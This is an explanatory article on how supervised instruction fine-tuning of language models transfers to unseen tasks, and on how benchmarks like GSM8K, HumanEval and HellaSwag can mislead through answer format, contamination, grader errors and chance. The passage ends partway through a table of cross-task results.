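# What supervised fine-tuning transfers to unseen tasks, and how researchers study fast learning during instruction tuning

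## What is supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and what counts as an unseen task?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in building a large language model. Developers take a model that can already continue general text and train it further on prompts, each paired with the answer it should give. A collection of these pairs is called an *instruction dataset*, and it can be small, with a thousand or twenty thousand examples. Training on it often affects how the model performs on other tasks too. For example, training on mathematics solutions may raise a model's score on programming problems, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Researchers call the change in score on a task outside the training data *transfer*, and it can be negative. Studying transfer requires explaining what the training changes and measuring how different a test is from the training examples.

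### From pretraining to instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the *weights*, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use. If someone types a question, a base model may continue with more questions of the same kind (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*), because a list of questions is a plausible piece of text.

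Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer represents each token with a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, which a stack of *layers* revises one after another. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

Inside a layer, several *attention heads* work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with the ones before it, turns the comparisons into proportions, and blends in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A small network then processes each position separately. Hanada illustrates the need for several heads with the name "Franklin", which one head might connect with DNA and another with the hundred-dollar bill. Training determines what each head picks up. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised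 Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, treat heads as the basic functional units of the network and represent how a model handles a task as a table with one row per layer and one column per head.

### The loss

SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and changes which tokens count. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

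$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The prompt appears only as context, to the right of the bar, and the sum has no terms for its tokens. In pretraining, the sum includes all the text's tokens.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 + 5?" and the answer has three tokens: "12", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. Given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens, the model assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their negative natural logs are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which sum to a loss of 1.02. If training raises the probability of "12" to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. Developers usually divide the sum by the number of answer tokens, which makes the loss an average.

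Two features of this sum matter for transfer. It rewards agreement with the example answer, so a wrong example trains the model as effectively as a right one. It also gives the full stop the same weight as the number. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to correct this equal weighting in *What Should SFT Learn?*. They run a frozen copy of the base model over each answer twice, with and without the question, and give more weight to tokens that the question makes easier to predict. "12" is hard to predict without the question, while a full stop after a number is easy either way. This weighting beat the plain loss on mathematics and code benchmarks.

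Leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss is also a convention. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and answer tokens, and the conventional setting never had the best average score. The best settings beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the benefit of changing the weights, because the team tried 35 settings for each pair of model and dataset and picked the winner on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. The best of 35 settings will nearly always score higher than one chosen in advance.

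### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets the loss change every weight in the model. For a model with billions of weights that takes a lot of memory, and it leaves the developer with another complete copy to store for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that is now common. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $v$ produces

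$$h = W_0 v + BAv.$$

When $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is called the *rank*. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

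Despite this saving, LoRA performs almost as well as full fine-tuning on the trained task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared the two methods 72 times, across nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning reached a lower or equal loss every time, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) was about 33 times higher for LoRA, so a study that uses the same rate for both methods puts one of them at a disadvantage.

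Those losses come from further examples of the trained task, so they don't measure transfer, where the methods may well differ. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA keeps a model's token probabilities closer to the base model's and does less damage to earlier abilities. Rank also matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on instruction data at ranks 16 and 64 but caught up at 256. A small drop on untrained tasks after a low-rank run may therefore mean only that the run changed the model little.

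### Three distances

Three benchmarks come up again and again in this research, and they ask for quite different things.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets (six). Problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The model may write out its working, but only the final number is graded.

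*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should yield 12. A program then runs the model's code on several test cases, and the code has to pass them all.

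*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests commonsense by giving a model the start of a scene or how-to article and asking it to pick the likeliest of four endings. In one example, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to bathe it, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet before it runs off again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that another model misclassified as real. One wrong ending, for an article on driving, has the driver stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People chose correctly 95.6% of the time, and the best model of 2019 did so 47.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%.

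Any of these can be "unseen" in three senses, depending on the training data:

| Test | New questions of a trained task: train on | New task in the same subject: train on | New subject: train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K's own training problems | competition mathematics | Python functions |
| HumanEval | other short functions with descriptions | whole files of source code | school word problems |
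| HellaSwag | HellaSwag's own training scenes | pronoun puzzles that need commonsense | school word problems |

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, so researchers can easily test a model on new questions while keeping everything else the same. Even then, the form of the training answers strongly affects the score. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the training problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. HumanEval has no training set, so researchers who want one for code can use MBPP, a set of 974 entry-level Python problems. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) describes MBPP's split as 374 problems for training and 500 for testing.

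Changing the task within a subject is a bigger step, and it is hard to tell from the tasks' names how big. Gu and colleagues trained on 30,000 problems from one mathematics collection and tested on others, including recent competition papers. In code, Chen and colleagues trained a model called Codex on files from GitHub, and it solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. More training on standalone functions, which look much more like the test, raised this to 37.7%. Skill on one test may barely carry over to another even when they share a subject, a format and part of their source material. HellaSwag and its predecessor SWAG both ask for the best of four endings and draw on captions from the same collection of videos, but a model that Zellers and colleagues trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, compared with about 47% when it was trained on HellaSwag.

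The most distant unseen tasks are in a different subject from the training data. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics did not generalise to a programming benchmark, and that models fine-tuned on code did not generalise to mathematics benchmarks. Some of those models had no ordinary language pretraining and so had less to draw on in a new subject, which makes the result weak evidence about normal base models. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, by treating transfer within a domain and transfer to unseen domains as separate questions.

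### FLAN and what followed

The question took its present form in 2021, when Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google published *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing text datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

Wei and colleagues defined "unseen" more strictly than some earlier work, which had counted a task as unseen if its own dataset was missing from the training data. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and removed a whole cluster from training before testing on any part of it. Each held-out cluster therefore needed its own training run. Where two clusters were closely related, they removed both, so a model tested on whether one sentence implies another had not been trained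 on paraphrase either. They admit that sorting tasks into clusters is partly a matter of judgement.

FLAN did better than its base model on most held-out datasets when the prompt contained no worked examples (the *zero-shot* setting), though not on most of the commonsense and pronoun tasks phrased as sentence completion. It also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Scores on held-out tasks were substantially worse when the researchers trained on inputs and outputs without instructions, or with only the dataset's name in front, so practice on many tasks could not explain the whole gain.

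Wei and colleagues then varied the size of the model. Instruction tuning raised scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

That threshold has not held up as a general rule. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes fine-tuning Google's T5 models on up to 1,836 tasks. As tasks were added, held-out scores kept rising for every model size except the smallest, which peaked earlier. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, below the size at which FLAN's gains appeared. Training on a thousand examples from Alpaca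 or UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, improved most scores, while training on a thousand examples from the FLAN data lowered most of them. Model size alone can't explain this difference, since the models were the same, and the kind of data probably contributed to the losses of 2021.

FLAN used about a million pairs, but later work has tried far smaller sets, down to the thousand examples of LIMA. Training on so few examples takes little compute, so researchers can train hundreds of models. Harada and colleagues trained 1,070, mostly on 1,000 examples each and some on 20,000. They tested every model on the same twelve benchmarks, without FLAN's strict separation between training and test tasks. One of their training sets includes BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that is also one of the twelve benchmarks. Averages across these models and benchmarks therefore mix all three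 distances.

Answers in the training data have also grown longer. Many recent datasets include a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the answer, often by a stronger model. Researchers call it long when it includes exploring, checking and backtracking. The loss is summed over answer tokens, so when a trace runs to several thousand tokens and ends in a one-line conclusion, almost all of the training is on the reasoning. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) has a typical design. A 32-billion-parameter model writes labels and reasoning traces for 200,000 financial headlines, and an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on them. The held-out tests cover broad knowledge, graduate-level science and following exact instructions. They are used to detect what the smaller model loses, which is a different purpose from that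 of the held-out tasks in FLAN.

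## How is transfer measured, and what can make a score mislead?

The standard experiment needs one base model, one training set and a row of benchmarks. Researchers score the base model on every benchmark $b$, fine-tune it, score the result on the same benchmarks, and subtract:

$$\Delta_b = S_b^{\text{after}} - S_b^{\text{before}}.$$

Repeating this with other training sets gives a grid of scores, and each score on a task the model wasn't trained on measures transfer. Some studies condense the grid, for example into the Transferability Index, which compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gains in mathematics.

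Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, published a grid small enough to read by eye. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models, both came from fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA, so LLaMA supplies the "before" scores. Li and Flanigan compared the models on 16 classification tasks and, unusually, also searched the two fine-tuning datasets for examples of each task. Six of the tasks are below, with changes in percentage points:

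| Task | Examples in Alpaca's data | Alpaca's change | Examples in Vicuna's data | Vicuna's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 8 | +14.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0 | +3.1 | 33 | +10.6 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0 | −0.4 | 28 | +10.0 |
| Metaphor in headlines (NewsMet) | 4 | +7.2 | 0 | −11.4 |
| Whether a writer is committed to a claim (CB) | 0 | +9.8 | 0 | −23.2 |
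| False premises in questions (CREPE) | 0 | +24.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the full grid, the score rose in all five cells where the training data contained more than one example of the task. In the 18 cells with no examples, it rose in 4 and fell in 14. Much of what looks like transfer here is probably ordinary training on the task. However, the largest gain in the grid (Alpaca on CREPE) occurred with no examples of the task in the training data.

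Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that affects both equally, but quite a few things affect one more than the other, and these cause the errors.

### Answer format

A base model may be able to solve a problem but score zero because it answers in a form the grader doesn't recognise. Fine-tuning on almost any instruction dataset helps the model answer in the expected form. The score before fine-tuning therefore understates the model's ability, and the gain overstates how much that ability improved.

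One check that needs no training is to put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model by 20 to 54 points, which closed much of the gap to the instruction-tuned version. If a base model scored 30% zero-shot and 55% with examples, and its fine-tuned version scored 62%, the reported gain would be 32 points, but a better prompt alone would achieve 25 of them.

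In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had under-reported the starting model's score. They report that in several cases the trained model scored below a properly measured baseline. A fine-tuning study that takes its baseline from a careless zero-shot run also has this problem.

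Few-shot scores can mislead too. Even with examples, Gemma's base model wrote the numbered steps the experimenters wanted in at most 22% of its answers, so the examples had not fully fixed the format. Examples also show the model how to solve the problems, as well as how to format its answers. Few-shot prompting can also fall well short of fine-tuning. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics in Bangla, found it generally weaker, and fine-tuning raised one model, Mathstral 7B, from 6% to 44%. It makes sense to report zero-shot and few-shot scores for both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

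### Training on the test task

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar tasks, even if no test questions leaked into its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that this practice is legitimate but distorts comparisons between models.

They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Larger models trained on more text do better, so they first had to account for computing power. They fitted the accuracy $A$ of each model with

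$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to climb above the random-guessing level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the lead of newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the lead had come mostly from more training on this kind of question.

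Two further experiments make the explanation more convincing, despite the possibility that so much fine-tuning flattens any difference between models. In one, the team used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, much like the lead of the newer models. The lead disappeared when both groups received the same further training.

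The other experiment changed only the format of HellaSwag. Researchers usually score it by checking which of four endings the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead on that version. When the team listed the endings as lettered options and had the model choose one, newer models led by 11.4 points. Fine-tuning all the models on training data for MMLU, a different benchmark, cut the lead to 0.9 points. The newer models had learned how to answer lettered questions, since memorising HellaSwag should have given them some advantage on the usual version as well.

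A training set with many lettered multiple-choice questions can raise scores on a whole row of multiple-choice benchmarks in the grid. This is transfer by definition, but it is weak evidence of better commonsense or knowledge. Gains also depend on the base model's earlier training. Older models gained far more from the same fine-tuning than newer ones, often rising tens of points from chance level. A dataset may therefore look very effective on a model that has seen few such tasks and nearly useless on one like Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pretraining.

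The remedy, called *train-before-test*, is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, average agreement rose from 76% of model pairs to 88%.

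In a transfer experiment, train-before-test would mean training both the base model and its fine-tuned version on the benchmark's own training examples before testing them. If the fine-tuned version still scores higher, that is good evidence that the earlier fine-tuning taught it something lasting. A lost advantage is harder to interpret, because mathematics training, for example, may really have made the model more careful with arithmetic, and the GSM8K examples may then have taught the base model the same thing. Train-before-test also measures how well a model can perform after preparation, whereas studies of unseen tasks are usually meant to measure how well it performs without any.

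In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) raise the more practical objection that many benchmarks have no suitable training set, and the choice of a substitute changes the result. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, its accuracy on MATH500 (500 competition problems) varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

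Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs one labelled example. The model first trains on that example until it learns the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, so this step doesn't need the correct answers. The choice of labelled example changed MATH500 scores by less than a point.

Under direct evaluation, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. After Wang and Heckel put all of them through this procedure, the lead nearly disappeared. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which stayed ahead after supervised fine-tuning on a much stronger model's reasoning. The 27-point lead calls for some caution because it comes from scores in earlier papers, while the later comparison uses Wang and Heckel's own test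 conditions. Those conditions cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, which is short for models that reason at length. The procedure also trains models on the test questions, which may improve a base model as well as prepare it for the test. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were very close.

The procedure doesn't suit code, because two correct programs can look different, so a majority vote means little. It can also go badly wrong on unfamiliar tasks. Without the labelled example, a model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a test of medical diagnosis.

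### Leaked questions

The best-known way for a score to mislead is a leak, where the training data contain a test question or a close copy. But a dataset without leaks can still closely resemble the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions raised scores nearly as much as training on the test questions themselves.

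Auditors look for test items that have leaked into training data by comparing texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from GSM8K, MATH-500 and other benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. The audit combines three methods: searching for identical stretches of text, retrieving near-duplicates, and assessing whether two texts have the same meaning. It compares full problem statements but not answers.

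The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies shows why one method of finding leaked test items is not enough. A search for identical text finds an exact copy. It may find only fragments if someone changes Beth to Omar and cookies to muffins, and if they rewrite the whole story around the same sum, only a comparison of meaning has much chance of finding it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites evidence that text matching misses paraphrased test items, and that items also leak through datasets derived from benchmarks. Whole tasks can also appear in both training and test data. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) points out that RTE and COPA, for example, belong to both the FLAN training collection and the SuperGLUE benchmark.

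Researchers can audit a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples for overlap with the test data, but they usually can't audit the base model's pretraining text. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that most models have no public figures on overlap and that outsiders can't compute them without the training data. Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score helps, because both models have seen the same pretraining text, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. The base model might have memorised an answer but give it only after fine-tuning has taught it to respond in the right form.

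Without the training data, researchers need indirect evidence of whether a model has seen a task. Li and Flanigan asked models to produce examples of a task and checked whether their answers reproduced a dataset word for word. A positive result on either test is strong evidence of exposure, but a negative result proves little. They also compared scores on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. Models beat a trivial baseline (always giving the most common label) much more often on the older datasets. Comparing by date catches more cases, but it can also mislead. Later GPT-3 models did well on one dataset released after their cutoff, possibly because its creators had already run it through OpenAI's models while testing.

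### Misread answers and unreliable judges

Most benchmarks use a program to find the answer in the model's output. For MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, Wang and Heckel's program looks for a boxed final answer and, if there isn't one, reads the first line. A model that reasons first and gives the correct option on a later line, without a box, gets no credit.

Base models' scores are especially easy to misinterpret. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models for reasoning, describes a base model that continued a question with a wrong option and then explained, as a teacher would, why that option was wrong. A grader that checks only the first answer letter would count this output as a reasoning failure.

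Fine-tuning can also damage a model's answer format, and the resulting drop in score looks like negative transfer. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured how often models gave GSM8K answers in the required format. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so 99.8% of the time after ordinary SFT, but never after a variant that concentrates on the final-answer tokens. Any grader that depends on the format would give the second model a score of zero, regardless of its arithmetic ability.

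For open-ended answers, researchers often have another language model choose the better of two responses. In *ReIFE* (2024), Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters made the right choice about 84% of the time. If its mistakes are random and the fine-tuned model truly wins a share $w$ of comparisons, the judge reports

$$0.84w + 0.16(1-w) = 0.16 + 0.68w.$$

A real improvement of 10 points then shows up as 6.8. Random mistakes only shrink a real difference, but bias can produce a difference where none exists. If the judge scores long answers higher and fine-tuning makes answers longer, the score rises even when quality doesn't. Checking a sample by hand, separately for each model, gives some idea of how large this effect is.

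### Chance

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark is a limited sample of questions. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model's underlying success rate is $p$, one such result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average over $n$ independent questions has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$. For GSM8K, that gives $\sqrt{0.25/1319} = 0.014$, or 1.4 points. The last column below multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$, because two scores are being compared, and by 1.96, the usual threshold for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

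| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% | Smallest significant difference between two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 3.6 points | 9.8 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | 10.8 points |

By this standard, a five-point gain on HumanEval means almost nothing. But the calculation treats the scores as if each model had sat a different exam, when in fact both answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the scores question by question and computing the standard error of those differences. The variance of a difference is

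$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

so the more two models agree about which questions are hard, the less noise remains.

Suppose a base model solves 82 of the 164 HumanEval problems and its fine-tuned version solves 90, a gain of 4.9 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, they are compatible with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. Comparing the models problem by problem gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, because it shows how many results changed, which a table of averages doesn't. If the fine-tuned model solves ten problems that the base model missed and misses two that it solved, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, and the range narrows to between 0.8 and 9.0. If it gains 40 problems and loses 32, the net gain is the same, but the standard error is 5.2 points and the result could easily be luck.

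Answers also vary when a model draws its tokens at random, and averaging over several answers per question reduces that variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to 8 for typical pairs of models, and that pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4. Making the model always pick its most probable token removes the randomness, but it is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller shows, it can increase the variation between questions and change the average score.

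The standard error formula needs adjusting when questions are related. MGSM, a multilingual test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating them as 2,500 independent questions gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but Miller gets 1.62 after grouping the translations of each problem. Scores on very small tests are even less reliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on AIME'24, which has 30 questions. Changing only the hardware and software moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs. In their re-evaluation, gains from SFT held up better than gains from reinforcement learning.

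The discussion so far treats the two models as fixed, but a claim about a *training set* must also hold when the model is trained again with the examples in a different order. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Statistically significant differences between them appeared more often than chance predicts on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag. Large grids of results also make false positives more likely. With twelve independent benchmarks and no real transfer, there is a 46% chance that at least one cell passes the 5% threshold.

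### What a transfer experiment should report

A convincing study reports the base model's zero-shot and few-shot scores, and tests the base and fine-tuned models with the same prompts, sampling settings and token limits. For each benchmark, it reports the number of questions, how many only the fine-tuned model answered correctly, how many only the base model did, and an uncertainty interval for the difference in scores. It includes training runs with several seeds and describes how the researchers checked for overlap between the training data and the test questions. Where a benchmark has its own training set, it is also worth comparing the two models after training both on that set (train-before-test).

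An evaluation should also test more than one checkpoint, since performance can dip temporarily early in training, and it should report answer length. *Large Language Models* (2026) recommends giving the number of generated tokens alongside accuracy, because if a model writes five times as much, its gain may come from the longer answers.

Few of these measures separate the effect of the training subject from the effect of fine-tuning itself. To separate them, researchers need a control model, made by training the same base model for just as long on answers in the same format about a different subject. If training on mathematics raises the HumanEval score by five points and training on cookery questions raises it by four, about one point of the gain comes from the mathematics.

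## What improves when a model is fine-tuned on mathematics or on code?

Fine-tuning a model on mathematics or code raises its scores in that subject, but researchers disagree about how much training on one improves the other. A popular rule of thumb is that code training helps with mathematics but mathematics training doesn't help with code. Some experiments support this, and others suggest the opposite. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary instruction data, with answers ranging from a few words to a few hundred, and may not apply to long reasoning traces.

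### Ten datasets and twelve benchmarks

Harada and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, four built mainly for English, four for Chinese and four for Japanese. They drew 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets and trained every model on each set, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Each run made ten passes over its examples and took about half an hour. They also trained on all the datasets together and on all but one, which brought the total to 1,070 fine-tuned models. The main results cover ten of the base models because the other two had problems in testing.

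| Training set | Contents | Average words per example | Effect on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | general instructions with machine-written answers | 122 | raised most of them |
| UltraChat | opening exchanges of chatbot conversations | 397 | raised most of them |
| LIMA | about 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers | 392 | smaller gains than Alpaca or UltraChat |
| MathInstruct | problems from 13 sources, with worked solutions | 125 | raised GSM8K and MATH in particular |
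| OpenMathInstruct | machine-written solutions that use Python | 140 | raised GSM8K and MATH in particular |
| Magicoder | programming instructions | 300 | raised code scores, and a wider range of others than the mathematics sets did |
| FLAN (three subsets) | older language tasks rewritten as instructions | 22 to 262 | lowered most of them |

CodeAlpaca, a collection of short programming tasks, completes the ten.

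FLAN's one clear success was on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual knowledge whose training questions are included in the FLAN data. It may have failed on the other tests because much of FLAN consists of questions with answers of a few words, and a model that learns to answer word problems that briefly doesn't write out the steps needed to solve them. Cobbe and colleagues saw this effect on GSM8K, where training on final answers alone gave about a quarter of the score that training on full solutions did.

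Harada and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that the best dataset gets 1 and the worst gets −1. The grid therefore shows which datasets suit a benchmark more clearly than it shows the size of the differences, since a spread of two points looks the same as a spread of twenty. The averages also hide large differences between base models. Some improved with almost any training set, while others barely changed. Models from the same family responded similarly, even when one had further pretraining in Chinese or Japanese. Gains from English training also carried over to other languages, as models that improved on the English MMLU tended to improve on its Chinese and Japanese counterparts.

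Benchmarks grouped together in much the same way in every model, so training that raised GSM8K scores usually raised MATH scores too. The effects of training datasets were less consistent, and two datasets could have similar effects on one base model but conflicting effects on another. This is a good reason to distrust any general rule about code and mathematics that rests on a single base model, as some of the best-known results do.

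### Familiar wording and familiar topics

To find out what makes a dataset useful, Harada and colleagues compared the gains with several properties of the training text. The best predictor was perplexity, which puts the average loss per token on a more readable scale:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that splits its probability equally among $k$ tokens at every step has a perplexity of $k$. The three-token answer to "What is 7 + 5?" had a total loss of 1.02, so its average loss is 0.34 and its perplexity is 1.4. Across many models and benchmarks, the datasets that already had low perplexity under the base model produced the larger gains.

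Similarity of content was a much worse predictor of the gains. The team scored how closely each training set resembled each benchmark with BERTScore, which compares texts using the vectors that a smaller language model assigns to their words. The scores had a correlation of 0.112 with the gains, which is too weak to distinguish from zero and accounts for about 1% of the variation. The average length of the training texts correlated only modestly with the gains.

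Mathematics data still helped most with mathematics, and code data with code. But those pairs make up a small part of the grid, and the similarity between training data and task does little to predict the other results.

Low perplexity could help by preserving the model's other abilities. If the model already finds an answer likely, the loss is small and training has less to change. Harada and colleagues offer some evidence for this from the hidden states of one model, OLMo. After fine-tuning on one dataset, these states often separated examples from the other datasets less clearly than before. The researchers suspect that this is how the model loses skills, and they recommend training text close to what the base model would write.

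The evidence is a correlation across ten datasets, three of which are parts of FLAN. If FLAN has unfamiliar wording and also teaches terse answers, perplexity would predict its poor results even if the terseness alone caused them. Rewriting the same answers in more and less familiar words would separate the two explanations.

A more controlled experiment supports the weaker half of the finding, that resemblance is a poor guide to transfer. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) describes synthetic mathematics problems that vary the topic and the method of solution separately. For instance, a problem about mixing paints and one about train times have different topics but may both require simultaneous equations. With five base models and three training seeds, data that shared the target's method beat data that shared its topic in all 40 comparisons,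 even though the topic-matched data looked more like the target by two measures, one based on words and one on embeddings. Such measures detect a shared topic more easily than a shared method, which may be why BERTScore predicted so little.

### A small model, nine training sets

The best-known numbers for the asymmetry come from Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time, using LoRA at rank 64. They then tested each version on all the tasks without worked examples in the prompt. A larger Llama model compared every answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Part of their matrix, in percent correct, looks like this:

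| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | Goat (large-number arithmetic) | Magicoder (code) | Flipkart (sentiment of shop reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 |
| MetaMath (word problems) | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 |
| Goat | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 |
| Magicoder | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 |
| Flipkart | 14.59 | 5.96 | 21.84 | 92.65 |
| PAWS (spotting paraphrases) | 8.57 | 7.75 | 20.75 | 12.10 |

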